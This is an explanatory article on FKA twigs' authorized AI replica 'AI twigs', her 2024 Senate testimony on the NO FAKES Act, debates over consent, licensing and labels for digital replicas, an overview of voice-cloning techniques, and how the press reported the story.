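# FKA twigs' authorized AI replica, "AI twigs", and the case for consensual digital twins

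## What FKA twigs told the Senate about AI twigs

On 30 April 2024, the British singer, dancer and actor FKA twigs told a US Senate subcommittee that they had spent the past year developing a deepfake of themselves. They described a copy trained in their personality that could speak many languages in their exact tone of voice. In writing, they named it AI twigs. They were asking for a law against copies made without consent, and they used AI twigs as an example of the same technology under an artist's own control.

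FKA twigs is the stage name of Tahliah Debrett Barnett, who grew up in Cheltenham, England, and worked as a backup dancer in pop videos before releasing a first EP in 2012. By the time of the hearing, they had released two studio albums and a mixtape and were working on a third studio album, *Eusexua*, which came out in 2025. They record for Atlantic, a Warner Music Group label, and Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, testified alongside them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *The NO FAKES Act* (2024), lists four other witnesses: a union negotiator for actors and recording artists, a lawyer for the film studios, the head of the music streaming trade body and a law professor.

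The hearing was about a draft bill, the NO FAKES Act. Senator Chris Coons, who chaired it, explained that the bill would make people and companies liable for producing an unauthorized digital replica of someone's voice or likeness, and platforms liable for hosting one they knew was unauthorized. Congress had still not passed the bill in May 2026, when its sponsors introduced a revised version. Senator Blackburn's office announced the revision in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.

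Twigs called AI twigs a deepfake, which is an unusual use of the word. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that realistically imitates a real person, and most people use the word to mean an imitation made without consent. Coons's examples were of that kind, such as a clone of President Biden's voice telling people to stay home during the New Hampshire primary. In voice cloning, a speech model takes in recordings of a person and then produces new words in that person's voice. The bill uses the term "digital replica", which covers realistic copies whether or not the person agreed to them. Lisa Ramsey, the law professor on the panel, described a digital replica as a recording "nearly indistinguishable from that person's actual voice, image, or visual likeness". In the bill's terms, AI twigs was an authorized digital replica.

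### The written and the spoken description

Public information about the replica comes from a handful of sentences, two of them in the written testimony. In *Statement for US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property*, FKA twigs (2024) described developing "my own deepfake version of myself", with the singer's personality and tone of voice and the ability to speak many languages. FKA twigs planned to use AI twigs "later this year" to extend the singer's reach and "handle my online social media interactions" while the singer made art in the studio.

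Witnesses had five minutes each to summarize their testimony, so twigs had to cut. *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), a lightly edited record of the hearing for the website Tech Policy Press, shows that twigs repeated the first sentence almost word for word but dropped the sentence about social media, and with it the name AI twigs. At this point twigs also told the senators something that was not in the written text: "This, however, is all under my control and I can grant or refuse consent". They said they could do so in a way that was meaningful. The trade magazine Pollstar quoted the same words in *FKA Twigs Testifies As Congress Makes Early Moves On AI Abuse Protection*, so the transcript's editing did not introduce them.

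Twigs gave no reason for the change, and no senator in the transcript brought up the social media plan. Twigs may have trimmed the remarks to save time, although they added a new sentence in the same spot. They may also have had second thoughts about telling senators that software would be answering fans. Both versions became public. Music Business Worldwide had the prepared text before the hearing began and reported, in *FKA Twigs voices support for NO FAKES Act in prepared remarks*, that twigs would launch an AI version of themselves later that year.

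Twigs gave the most concrete description of the replica when Coons asked how they were using AI as a creative tool. They said that over the past year they had been creating an AI version of themselves to reach more fans and speak to them "in the nuance of their language". So far they had "explored French, Korean and Japanese", so they could explain their upcoming album in depth to fans who spoke those languages. The replica could also help with promotion, which twigs said required a lot of press and "one-liners". If a line was "something simple that doesn't really require my heart", the replica could supply it, leaving twigs more time to make art. Twigs then turned to the reason for their testimony, the songs online that imitated them without permission.

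FKA twigs mentioned the replica again near the end, when answering Senator Thom Tillis. They said they had "been experimenting with deepfake" and that it was going to help fans across the world understand them.

These accounts are consistent, but they give different impressions of how far along the project was. In the prepared text, twigs said they had developed the replica and that it could speak many languages. In conversation, twigs said they had been creating it, had explored three languages and were experimenting. "Explored" could cover anything from a polished demonstration to a few test clips. Twigs mentioned the personality training in the written statement and the spoken opening, but not in the answers to senators, and never said what it consisted of. The senators did hear a voice clone that afternoon, when Tillis played part of a recent track with an AI imitation of the late rapper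 Tupac Shakur. Nobody played AI twigs, so the claim that its voice was "exact" rests on twigs's word.

### What such a replica requires

Twigs did not specify a developer, model, training data or safeguards. The account below therefore covers the general technique, and AI twigs may have differed from it in any of its details.

The first component is a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly. It generates the replica's words. By default, it doesn't write like any particular person, but developers have two common ways to change that. They can give the model a description of the person at the start of every conversation, along with relevant passages from old interviews, lyrics or notes. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the person's own words until its phrasing becomes more like theirs. Fine-tuning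 is good at capturing a manner of speaking but much less reliable for storing facts, so developers often use both methods. The phrase "trained in my personality" would fit either one. In both cases, the model learns patterns from what the person has said before, so it can only extrapolate on subjects the person has never discussed.

The model can then write in English and have the text translated, or write directly in Korean. Korean shows why twigs's phrase about nuance sets a demanding standard. Its verb endings show whether the speaker is being intimate, politely friendly or formal with the listener, which English sentences don't mark. A person or a software default has to decide whether twigs addresses Korean fans as friends or as an audience, and an artist who doesn't read Korean can't directly check which one the model used.

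The replica also needs her voice. Voice cloning used to require hours of recordings of one speaker. Newer systems use zero-shot cloning, in which a model that was never trained on the speaker copies the voice from a short recording. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union negotiator on the panel, told the senators that a few seconds of audio could be enough for a realistic depiction. *X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small open model that works this way in 30 languages, including twigs's three, and traces cross-language zero-shot cloning to YourTTS, a 2022 system that handled only a handful of languages. So what twigs described was feasible in 2024, though less routine than it has become since.

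X-Voice addresses the difficulty of reproducing someone's "exact tone of voice" while pronouncing the words clearly. It first turns the text into phonetic symbols, mostly from one international alphabet, so that languages share a common set of sounds. It then starts from random noise and reshapes it in small steps into a map of which frequencies sound at which moment. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the reference recording and another without it, then exaggerates the difference to bring the output closer to the speaker's voice. It makes a similar comparison with and without the text and language label to improve pronunciation. In the older model that X-Voice builds on, one setting controls both adjustments. A low setting preserves the voice's timbre but slurs the words, while a high one makes the words clearer but the voice somewhat less like the speaker's. Xu and colleagues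 gave each adjustment its own setting in X-Voice.

They also had to deal with what they call accent leakage. A recording of someone speaking English carries both the timbre of the voice and the habits of an English speaker, so a model that copies everything will produce Korean with an English accent. Labeling the text with the target language did not fix this, so they also had to feed the label in at a second point, where it steers the whole utterance. It's unclear what counts as an exact replica here, because one that speaks Korean like a native of Seoul has the singer's timbre but someone else's accent, and in that respect it sounds less like the singer would.

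Systems still differ a good deal in how well they do this. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) compares six of them on a test where the reference voice speaks one language and the output is in another. The error rate is the share of words or characters that come out wrong, which researchers usually measure by running the audio through a speech recognizer. With an English voice and Chinese output, error rates ranged from 6.16% for the paper's own system to 13.50% for CosyVoice 2, which dates from late 2024. With a Japanese voice and Chinese output, the newer system's error rate was 4.87% and CosyVoice 2's was 48.10%. The test covered only Chinese and English output, so it has no figure for Korean, and a commercial product or a model trained at length on one singer might have done better in 2024. Still, anyone releasing cloned speech at the time of the hearing would have been wise to have a native speaker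 listen to it first.

AI twigs may have had no face at all, since twigs spoke only of its personality, voice and languages. The word "deepfake" makes many people think of video, and software can generate a talking head or alter the mouth in existing footage to match new audio, but a deepfake doesn't have to include a face.

### One answer in Korean, produced two ways

The components can go together in ways that leave the artist with very different amounts of say. Suppose that twigs wants Korean fans to know where a song on the new album came from. (The details here are invented.)

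In the first arrangement, twigs writes the answer: "I wrote this one in a week, after a night out dancing, and I nearly left it off the record." A translator puts it into Korean, choosing politely friendly verb endings, and the speech model turns the text into audio in twigs's voice. A Korean speaker listens and catches a wrong syllable in the word for "dancing", so the team generates the line again. Twigs approves the file before it goes out. The language model contributes at most a draft. Mistakes are possible at every stage, but each can be caught before a fan hears it, and the thought in the answer is twigs's own. But the replica can answer only questions that somebody anticipated.

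In the second arrangement, a fan opens a chat window and types, in Korean, "Who is this song about?" The software sends the language model the persona description, a few passages from twigs's interviews and the conversation so far. The model generates a reply in Korean, the speech model voices it, and the fan hears it seconds later, without anyone having read it first. The answer may be fine if the interviews cover the point. Otherwise the model may decline to answer, or it may generate something plausible, such as that the song is about a breakup last spring. In that case, the fan has heard a statement about twigs's private life, in twigs's voice and from an official source, that twigs never made and doesn't know exists.

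Developers can make this less likely by blocking topics, instructing the model to stick to the supplied passages, running a second model over each reply before it goes out, and keeping logs for a human to read afterwards. These measures don't remove every error, and a human reading the logs can catch a bad reply only after the fan has heard it. A more restricted model could pick the closest match from answers that twigs approved in advance, or draft replies for a person to approve before they are sent. Approving each draft keeps the artist's veto but loses much of the time saved.

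The written statement seems to describe a more independent system than twigs's answer to Coons does. The uses she described to Coons, explaining an album and handing out one-liners, fit the scripted arrangement, in which the replica needs little personality because the software delivers the artist's own words in Korean. Training in personality makes more sense if the replica composes its own replies. That is also the most natural reading of "handle my online social media interactions", although the phrase could mean drafting replies for an assistant to check. Her sentence about control is easy to believe if the replica follows scripts, but in open chat control would depend on safeguards, and she described none.

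### Who built it

"I have developed" could describe several arrangements. Twigs may have commissioned the replica from a studio, or worked with a voice-cloning company or their own engineers. Twigs did not say who held the recordings and the voice model, or whether fans would know when they were dealing with the replica.

After the hearing, Senator Tillis sent Barnett written questions about takedown rules, licensing, state law, unintended consequences of the bill and the harm that unauthorized fakes do to artists. None of the questions concerned AI twigs, and her four pages of replies, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Tahliah Debrett Barnett (FKA twigs)* (Barnett, 2024), add nothing about how it worked or who made it. The closest they come is a remark that artists "who want to lean into AI" should be able to profit from licensing their own identities. No later account naming a developer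 had come to light by December 2026, though a passing remark in an interview could easily have been missed.

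## The argument that consent separates a digital twin from a deepfake

FKA twigs told the senators about AI twigs to make the moral point that the artist's consent determines whether a voice clone is acceptable, even if the same software makes both authorized and unauthorized clones. A digital twin is a replica that acts for the person it copies, with that person's consent. On this view, consent rather than technology would distinguish it from a deepfake.

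In the prepared statement, FKA twigs wrote that the way they move on camera and sound through a microphone is "not by chance". It comes from two decades of work in dance and music, and from parents who made sacrifices to pay for the lessons. Twigs described the result as both their identity and their livelihood, so anyone who copies it takes part of both. The copier can also make the voice say anything, and listeners will attribute the words to twigs. Twigs offered AI twigs as a case where the same technique does no harm, because they could grant or refuse consent. If the technique is the same and only the unauthorized copy is wrong, it must be wrong because consent is missing.

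Consent determines whether many acts are acceptable. Driving off in a friend's car, for example, is borrowing if the friend agreed beforehand and theft if not. But comparing AI twigs with the deepfakes of twigs isolates the effect of consent only if the two are otherwise alike, and they were not. The deepfakes were whole songs that strangers had made and passed off as real, while the uses twigs proposed for AI twigs, at least in her spoken testimony, were promotional one-liners and explanations of an album. AI twigs may have seemed harmless partly because she proposed to do so little with it.

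### The harms of an unauthorized copy

In Iyer's transcript, twigs describes finding songs online that were supposedly their collaborations with other artists, but that they never made. A faker could change twigs' lyrics, pair them with someone they would never work with, or spoil the surprise of a collaboration they did hope to make. Twigs said that they work slowly and precisely and that fans trust them for it, so fakes would make fans doubt the real songs too.

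Damage to a reputation is hard to undo. Twigs told the senators that 85 of their unreleased songs had leaked in the previous six months, and that their label had quickly removed them from the internet. Twigs was more afraid of an offensive remark in a cloned voice, because a front-page scandal gets only a tiny correction. Something similar had happened to Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the SAG-AFTRA negotiator. In late 2023, while union members were voting on a contract he had negotiated, someone posted a deepfake in which he urged them to reject it. Crabtree-Ireland (2024) recounted in *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* that the caption disclosed the fake in fine print, but many members never read it and asked him why he opposed his own deal.

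Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music Group, added an economic harm. Each streaming service has a fixed amount of revenue to share out, so fake twigs songs leave less for the real ones. If a service divides the money in proportion to plays, the artist loses a play whenever a fan picks a fake over a genuine song, and a fan who listens to both still makes every genuine play worth slightly less. Barnett made the same point in written answers to Senator Tillis. The wording is so close to Kyncl's, down to the prediction that creativity "over time will be stifled", that the revenue argument may well have started with the label.

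Consent removes some of these harms but not others. An artist who authorizes a replica can collect the money it earns and choose its collaborators. But an authorized replica can still say something offensive, and the remark would be harder to disown because it came from an official source. Trust is a harder problem, because twigs says fans value twigs's work for the care that goes into it, yet twigs wanted the replica for the lines that don't require their heart.

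### What the artist agrees to

When twigs approves a Korean recording of a line they wrote, their consent covers those words. In open chat, twigs would have consented only to the system, not to each sentence it produces. They could switch it off, which the victim of a deepfake can't do, but the offending sentence would already have gone out. As twigs said of fakes, "once something is out in the world, we can't take it back".

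A defender of AI twigs could answer that artists have long had publicists write their posts and assistants answer their fan mail, and few people imagine that the star approved each line. That seems right for routine messages. But a publicist can usually recognize an awkward question and ask the artist what to say. Publicists also don't answer in the artist's own voice.

Lisa Ramsey, the law professor on the panel, came closest to this problem. In *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey* (2024), she argued that people should consent to each different use of their replica, and that this consent should be informed, written, separately negotiated and tied to a specific purpose, such as one album or one film. Otherwise, she warned, a company with a broad license could program the replica to make racist or sexist comments. Under her rule, a company with a license for album promotion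 could not use twigs's voice to sell insurance. But the rule would not settle what the replica may say to promote the album, a question that comes up with every reply in open chat.

The witnesses were commenting on an October 2023 discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2023* (2023), which didn't help much here. It defined a digital replica as a representation of someone's image, voice or visual likeness "fixed in a sound recording or audiovisual work". An approved clip in Korean fits that definition easily. Speech that software generates live for a single fan arguably fits only if someone records it, and typed replies don't fit, however well they imitate twigs's personality. Yet the written statement described AI twigs handling social media, where much of the conversation is typed.

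### What the fans know

An artist's consent gives whoever runs the software permission to imitate the artist, but fans can't tell from that consent whether the artist or the software is answering them. Twigs didn't mention a label for AI twigs at the hearing, and no senator asked about one. A fan who had never heard twigs speak Korean might suspect that the software wrote a fluent message in Korean, but a typed reply in English would give no such clue.

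In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2024), Ramsey wrote that she generally wants to know whether the singer on her radio is human and whether the person named on a social media account wrote the text. She also thought authorized replicas could confuse the public, at least when someone has transferred or broadly licensed their replica rights to a company that speaks for them. No such company is involved when artists run their own replicas, but fans still can't tell which messages the artist wrote.

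Labels are the obvious remedy. Kyncl (2024), in *Written Remarks for the Record*, asked that AI developers label and watermark all their output, which would presumably include authorized replicas. Crabtree-Ireland warned the senators against relying on captions that people don't read. The 2023 draft did not require a label on an authorized replica. It mentioned disclaimers only to rule them out as a defense for people who made or spread unauthorized replicas. The film studios opposed a general labeling rule. In a statement on Senator Schumer's website, Sheffner, the lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, saw no reason to put "made with AI" on a scene of a superhero flying between skyscrapers. That is reasonable for a superhero film, whose audience already knows that the scene is invented, but someone waiting for a reply from a favorite singer may not know that it comes from a replica.

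Platforms can't easily tell an authorized replica from a deepfake, because a recording sounds the same whether or not the artist agreed to it. Ramsey gave this as a reason not to remove every digital replica automatically, and named twigs as an artist who makes authorized ones. She wanted people to be able to contest a takedown. Crabtree-Ireland (2024), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, preferred "notice and stay down", with no counter-notification. That would help an artist trying to get fakes removed, but if a stranger falsely reported a clip of AI twigs, twigs would need a way to get it restored.

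Tillis raised a more philosophical question about fans. He wondered whether billions of people might come to think machine-made art in general is as good as human work. Twigs had spoken of fans investing in them, and he asked, "How do you invest in a relationship with a machine?" Twigs replied that fans look to them for a "north star", and that changing the narrative of their work would mess with those fans' brains. Twigs said their own replica would help fans and wasn't harmful, because artists inherently want to express their emotions and be there for people.

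This explains who controls the machine, which isn't quite what Tillis asked. On the most charitable reading, the replica works as an interpreter, and the fan's relationship is still with twigs. That reading works if twigs writes the words. If the software composes them, the fan is confiding in a program that twigs has approved, and twigs may never learn what the fan said, even if her intentions are good.

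### Who holds the consent after a license

Twigs described a replica under their own control. Many artists would instead license one to a company, which would decide what it does. Suppose a 21-year-old singer, with a lawyer's advice, signs a fifty-year license for any use of their voice. Crabtree-Ireland raised a similar case at the hearing, and the witnesses' positions on it clearly differ.

The license would stand under the U.S. Senate draft, which treated the right as property that its owner could license in whole or in part, for any length of time. A license was valid if it was in writing and a lawyer represented the person, or if a union contract governed it. Within days of the draft's release, Jennifer Rothman, a leading scholar of publicity rights, warned that some of its provisions undercut the goal of protecting artists from AI substitutes (*Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living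 Performers' Rights over AI-Generated Replacements*, 2023).

Crabtree-Ireland proposed limiting any license or transfer during a person's life to perhaps seven years, to avoid what he called "digital indentured servitude". Under that limit, the singer would be free at about 28. Crabtree-Ireland's precedent was the seven-year rule that the actress Olivia de Havilland won against the long contracts of the old Hollywood studios.

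Ramsey suggested one to five years, and would also strike out "any use" so that the singer licenses their voice for one album, as a novelist licenses one book rather than everything they will ever write. For inexperienced signers and for children whose parents sign for them, she floated a right to revoke and renegotiate after about a year. She doubted that a lawyer would be enough protection, because the lawyer may only be able to tell a newcomer with no bargaining power that they can sign or walk away.

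Kyncl would let the deal stand, and would also let the singer sell the right entirely. When Tillis asked why a license wasn't enough, Kyncl said it should be the artist's choice. He also said recording contracts increasingly cover an artist's likeness because labels need those rights to act against fakes on the artist's behalf. That is a good reason to let a label enforce the right, but a weak reason to let it own a voice. Ramsey proposed separating enforcement from ownership, so that companies could sue over fakes without owning anyone's digital identity.

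Twigs' position is harder to determine. In her written answers, she asks for the freedom to license "on terms that I freely negotiate" and warns that too many restrictions would leave artists with a right they couldn't earn money from. She also accepts the lawyer requirement, asks for time limits with renewable terms, and rules out perpetual licenses. She doesn't say how many years a license should last, so it's unclear whether her limits would allow the fifty-year license.

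The film studios disliked the lawyer-or-union rule for a different reason. Sheffner (2024), in *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis*, pointed out that people may buy a house, join the army or adopt a child without a lawyer, and thought it odd to require one for a voice license. When Tillis mentioned complaints that the rule was a giveaway to Crabtree-Ireland's union, Crabtree-Ireland replied that labor law already has protections that workers can waive only through collective bargaining.

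Kyncl and Ramsey understand consent differently. Kyncl treats it like a sale, in which the artist decides once and is bound by the decision. Ramsey treats it as continuing control over one's identity, which a person shouldn't be able to sign away for decades. Twigs's defense of AI twigs depends on Ramsey's view. At 50, the singer in the example can't refuse any use of the replica, so it fails twigs's own test of being able to grant or refuse consent, even though every use is authorized on paper. Twigs's statement also called the rights at stake "inalienable", which in law means that their owner can't transfer them. A later version of the bill moved toward this view. It bars assignment during life, limits most licenses to ten years and requires a description of the intended uses, according to the University of Akron's *NO FAKES Act*.

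It is even harder to say whose consent counts after an artist dies. Under the 2023 draft, the right lasted for 70 years after death. Twigs and Crabtree-Ireland wanted it to last forever, and twigs planned to leave their estate clear instructions. Such instructions are a kind of advance consent, but most dead singers left none that anticipate voice cloning. Warner was already recreating the voice of Edith Piaf, who died in 1963, with her estate. Senator Coons had opened an earlier hearing with a clone of Frank Sinatra's voice, and noted that he had the rights holders' permission. Nobody can know whether Piaf or Sinatra would have agreed. An estate's permission may make these replicas lawful, but it isn't the kind of consent twigs claimed for AI twigs.

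### Films and the false autobiography

Benjamin Sheffner, speaking for the studios, argued that some replicas need no consent. His main example was *Forrest Gump*, the 1994 film in which altered footage shows Tom Hanks's character meeting Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. If the filmmakers had needed permission from the presidents' heirs, he said, the heirs could have censored any portrayal they disliked. Sheffner (2024), in *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner*, also cited the television series *For All Mankind*, which imagines that John Lennon survived 1980 and shows him criticizing President Reagan in an interview.

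Sheffner argued that a law against digital replicas restricts speech because of its content, and that the First Amendment fully protects films and songs. Courts would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Protecting a living performer's ability to earn a living might be such an interest, so Congress could forbid studios from replacing an actor with a replica, but not from depicting a real person in a film. The 2023 draft largely followed this reasoning by exempting documentaries, docudramas and biographical works that show someone "as that individual". Sheffner also warned that courts can strike down a whole statute if it covers too much protected speech, which would leave performers without any of its protections.

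Twigs asked to return to this point near the end of the hearing. If a film about an artist's life uses the artist's real face and voice, they said, it seems like an autobiography when it is really a biography by "a team of writers in Hollywood". Viewers know not to take an actor's performance too literally. In their written answers, Twigs added that a studio could place their face, voice and body in scenes that never happened, and they worried especially about young women being placed in intimate scenes. They did not consider it censorship to refuse consent, since the studio could still make the film with an actor.

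Twigs concedes that a studio may tell their life story without permission, so lack of consent alone doesn't make a portrayal wrong. The portrayal also has to use the person's real face or voice, so that it seems to come from them. *Forrest Gump* is an awkward case for this narrower claim, because it used real faces without permission, but audiences could tell from its premise that the meetings were invented. Viewers of a realistic drama about a living singer would find it much harder to tell what was invented.

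The case law doesn't decide the matter. Barnett understood that no court had read the First Amendment to require such a broad license. Sheffner cited several decisions in favor of filmmakers, including one in which de Havilland lost a claim against the makers of a television drama about Hollywood. But an actress played de Havilland in that series, and twigs would allow that kind of portrayal. Crabtree-Ireland wanted judges to weigh each case instead of applying blanket exemptions. He cited decisions that protected a video game's use of a pink-haired space reporter modeled on a real singer, but did not protect a football game that showed a real player playing football.

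Sheffner offered a compromise under which the exemption for biographical works would not apply where a work "is intended to create, and does create", the false impression of an authentic recording in which the person took part. A fake confession that a studio passed off as found footage would lose the exemption, but the biopic that worries twigs would keep it. The audience could know that twigs had no part in the film and still remember her face in a scene a screenwriter made up.

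## How the press received the disclosure

The first reports about AI twigs appeared on 30 April 2024, before the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing scheduled for 2:30 that afternoon. Reporters had only the written statement, and most led with its plan for the replica to handle twigs's social media. In *FKA Twigs has developed her own deepfake*, Reilly reported for Rolling Stone that the singer was developing an AI version of themselves "to engage with her fans", and called it the standout point of the testimony to come. But twigs left the social media plan out of the spoken remarks and gave the replica only a few sentences.

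Stereogum's *FKA Twigs Developing Deepfake To Talk To Fans* listed a new album, a film role and a recent collaboration, and said twigs was so busy that they were "apparently farming out" their social media to a deepfake. Music Business Worldwide reported that twigs had 2.4 million followers on Instagram, 735,000 subscribers on YouTube, 462,000 followers on X and 333,000 on TikTok. No artist could answer an audience of that size personally, but twigs never said which accounts the replica would handle or whether it would answer individual fans.

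These reports were less independent than their number suggests, since everything the outlets knew about the replica came from two sentences that FKA twigs had written. Stereogum credited Rolling Stone for the story and the trade site MusicAlly for the text of the statement. Dork's *FKA Twigs is set to introduce 'AI Twigs'* also credited Rolling Stone, and mxdwn relayed a report by Pitchfork. Two days later, Mouriquand (2024) cited Rolling Stone again in the Euronews article *FKA Twigs develops deepfake ‘AI Twigs’ to interact with fans*.

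### After the hearing

Later reports could add what twigs had told the senators, and outlets differed in how they combined her spoken answers with her written statement. BBC News' *FKA Twigs uses AI to create deepfake of herself* (2024) quoted the spoken answers and then introduced the social media plan separately, as "further written evidence". Dazed's *FKA twigs creates ‘digital clone’ to interact with fans* ran the two together, so that an answer to Senator Coons reads like part of the prepared text. TIME's *FKA twigs Creates Deepfake AI Version of Herself* (2024) came out after the hearing but quoted only the written statement, so its readers learned that the replica would run twigs's social media. Sky News relied on the spoken answers, so its readers learned instead that the replica would explain an album in Korean and supply promotional one-liners.

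BBC News opened by reporting that the deepfake would "interact with fans and journalists". Dazed used nearly the same words, and so did Ross (2024), in *FKA twigs says she’s developing her own deepfake in AI testimony*, for the dance music magazine Mixmag. This wording is a guess about what twigs meant, because the singer had told Coons that artists face a lot of press and promotion and that they could hand out a simple one-liner, which could be a quote for a press release as easily as an answer in an interview. If the replica was going to talk to journalists, these outlets had a professional interest in whether journalists would know they were talking to it, but none of the three raised the question.

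Other outlets treated the replica mainly as an example in a plea for regulation. Resident Advisor (2024), an electronic music magazine, opened with artists' rights over deepfakes and explained the bill before turning to the replica. It called twigs's control over the replica "the crux". Pollstar mentioned both the replica and the call for legal guardrails in its opening sentence. TIME used the phrase "a Special Use in Mind" in its headline, but its first line was about the dangers of AI.

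Most of the reports distinguished between authorized and unauthorized copies. Reilly did so in the second paragraph, and Mouriquand in the line under the headline. But the headlines at BBC News, Dazed and Euronews mentioned the deepfake twigs had made and not that twigs had gone to Washington to oppose the ones other people make. Anyone who read only those headlines would have taken the story as a curiosity.

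Vendrell's *FKA Twigs creates a deepfake to do publicity for her*, a piece for the FutureParty newsletter, dropped the contrast altogether. It mentioned that twigs spoke in support of legislation, then went straight to twigs' praise for AI tools under an artist's control. It left out the next sentence of the statement, about third parties who take an artist's identity, so readers could easily think the bill was meant to promote such tools.

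Vendrell also came closest to presenting the replica as a way to avoid fans, describing it as something that would do "all the work she doesn't want to do". Ntreh (2024), in *This is why British singer FKA Twigs has created an AI deepfake*, gave nearly the opposite motive, saying twigs had made it so that fans could feel closer to twigs. Each writer reported half of what twigs said in the spoken answers, where twigs wanted both to reach more fans in their own languages and to spend less time on promotion.

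### Claims that went beyond the testimony

Some mistakes were slips that don't affect the story. Dazed dated the written testimony to 30 June, though the same article gives the correct date elsewhere. Mouriquand named the wrong Senate subcommittee, probably because the caption on the agency photograph had the same error.

Other mistakes made the replica seem more finished than twigs had described it. Pollstar reported that twigs "uses the technology to interact with fans on social media", but in the written statement she said she would do this later in the year. Twigs had only "explored" French, Korean and Japanese, and Sky News quoted that word, but other outlets presented the experiment as a working feature. BBC News wrote that the clone would be able to communicate in the three languages, and Resident Advisor wrote that it can mimic twigs in them. Pollstar wrote that it can communicate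 in them and in English, though English is a safe guess.

Vendrell called the replica a chatbot, a word twigs never used in the written statement or the quoted answers. The word was a natural choice for software that handles "online social media interactions", and Vendrell was thinking of the celebrity chatbots that Meta was then offering. But a chatbot composes its own replies, and twigs's spoken answers fit a scripted replica at least as well. Mouriquand's explanation of "deepfake" was also misleading, because it described a photo or video made by manipulating someone's face or body, whereas twigs had mentioned only a voice and a personality.

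Leow (2024), in *FKA Twigs Crafts AI Deepfake Of Herself To Outline Importance Of Regulation*, and Savkoor, in *How FKA twigs Created Deepfake Of Herself To Make Impactful Statement*, both mistook the replica's purpose, presenting it as a kind of demonstration for lawmakers. Twigs did use it to illustrate an argument, but said it was made to engage with fans, speak more languages and free up time. The dates also suggest that it wasn't made for the hearing. Twigs said the work had taken the past year, which would put its start in about the spring of 2023, and the senators didn't release their draft bill until that October.

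Savkoor also called the replica "uncannily realistic", and it may be, but nobody at the hearing heard it. BBC News, TIME, Sky News and the others quoted the testimony, but none described a demonstration or quoted anyone who had worked on the project. The coverage therefore adds almost no evidence about the replica beyond what twigs said.

### The British survey

On 1 May, the day after the hearing, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians published a report on AI and music, and several British outlets covered the two stories together. APPG on Music's *Artificial Intelligence and the Music Industry* called for a new "personality right" that would protect a performer's voice, image, name and likeness. (An APPG, or all-party parliamentary group, is an informal group of members with a shared interest, and its reports are not official publications of Parliament.)

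The report included a survey by the polling company Whitestone Insight, which questioned 2,110 UK adults online on 20 and 21 March 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. In the survey, 83% agreed that the law should protect an artist's creative "personality" against copying with AI, and 83% supported clear labels on AI-generated songs. Smaller majorities were concerned about deepfakes of their favorite artists (62%) and about listening to AI-generated music without realizing it (55%).

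News reports made the result sound more specific. Sky News, and later Mouriquand, reported majority support for rules against deepfakes of stars, and gave Dua Lipa and Taylor Swift as examples. The two names seem to come from the press release, Record of the Day's *MPs Demand New Law To Stop AI Firms Deceiving Music Fans* (2024), which said 83% wanted action on deepfakes of those two singers. The statement behind that figure, as the APPG on Music gave it, didn't mention deepfakes or name any singer. The 62% result was about deepfakes, but it measured concern rather than support for a law.

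Sky News also credited the poll to the parliamentary group, but UK Music, the industry's trade body, commissioned it, and researched and paid for the whole report. With a sample of this size, random error would be only about two percentage points. But people tend to agree with statements pollsters read or show them, and campaigners for new rights have reason to choose statements that are easy to agree with. The survey is decent evidence that British adults favored some legal protection, but weaker evidence of the majority's exact size.

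The Whitestone poll isn't evidence about AI twigs. Whitestone did its interviews about six weeks before the hearing, and the statement about personality doesn't distinguish copying with permission from copying without it, so people who think artists may clone themselves and people who dislike every clone could both agree with it. The APPG on Music also cited an international poll for the record industry's global body, the IFPI, with a question closer to twigs's argument: 74% agreed that nobody should use AI to clone or impersonate artists "without authorisation". This shows only that people object to unauthorized clones. Going by the results given in the report, neither pollster asked how fans would feel about an authorized clone answering them.

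### Comments and criticism

There is very little direct evidence of what the public thought of AI twigs. Thred's *FKA Twigs proves AI can empower artists*, an opinion piece, quoted two Instagram users. One wrote, "Deep faking yourself? That's a new low", and the other called the news "the start of the end". Two comments don't measure public opinion, particularly when a columnist has picked them to argue against. The first is still interesting because it objects to twigs making the deepfake herself, which was supposed to make AI twigs acceptable. Her consent would not answer that objection.

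Thred argued that twigs was taking charge of a technology that others use against artists, and that fans might get "a more intimate and personalised connection". The first claim restates twigs's argument, and Thred gave no evidence for the second. The word "proves" is far too strong for a replica that no fan had yet used.

Music critics and scholars appear to have written very little about the case. The only substantial commentary from those weeks is a newsletter for Vox's Future Perfect section by Ford (2024), a reporter who also plays bass in an indie band and took the idea seriously. Ford called AI twigs little more than a side note to the hearing but kept thinking about it because musicians spend hours filming promotional clips when they could be writing songs. Ford argued that fans already know most major artists don't run their own accounts, so perhaps they want the feeling of intimacy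 more than actual intimacy. A replica could post to every fan in the fan's own language.

Ford's nearest comparison was Ashley, an AI phone banker that called voters for a Democratic primary candidate in Pennsylvania. Ashley could hold thousands of conversations at once, in the voters' own languages, which is roughly what an open-ended AI twigs would do for fans. But Civox, the company behind Ashley, made the voice robotic so that nobody would mistake it for a person. Twigs wanted the replica to have their exact tone of voice, so they would have had to find another way to tell fans it was an AI.

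Ford also interviewed Sarah Barrington, a deepfake detection researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who agreed with twigs about the principle of consent. In May 2024, OpenAI had withdrawn a voice assistant called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. Barrington said that the difference between Sky and AI twigs "is the idea of consent", but had doubts about control. Fans could check that a clip came from twigs's verified account, but Barrington could build a knockoff "in a day" and did not know how twigs would enforce sole ownership. Barrington's impression was that about 95% of deepfake uses were bad and 5% good, and that AI twigs added perhaps one percentage point to the good part.

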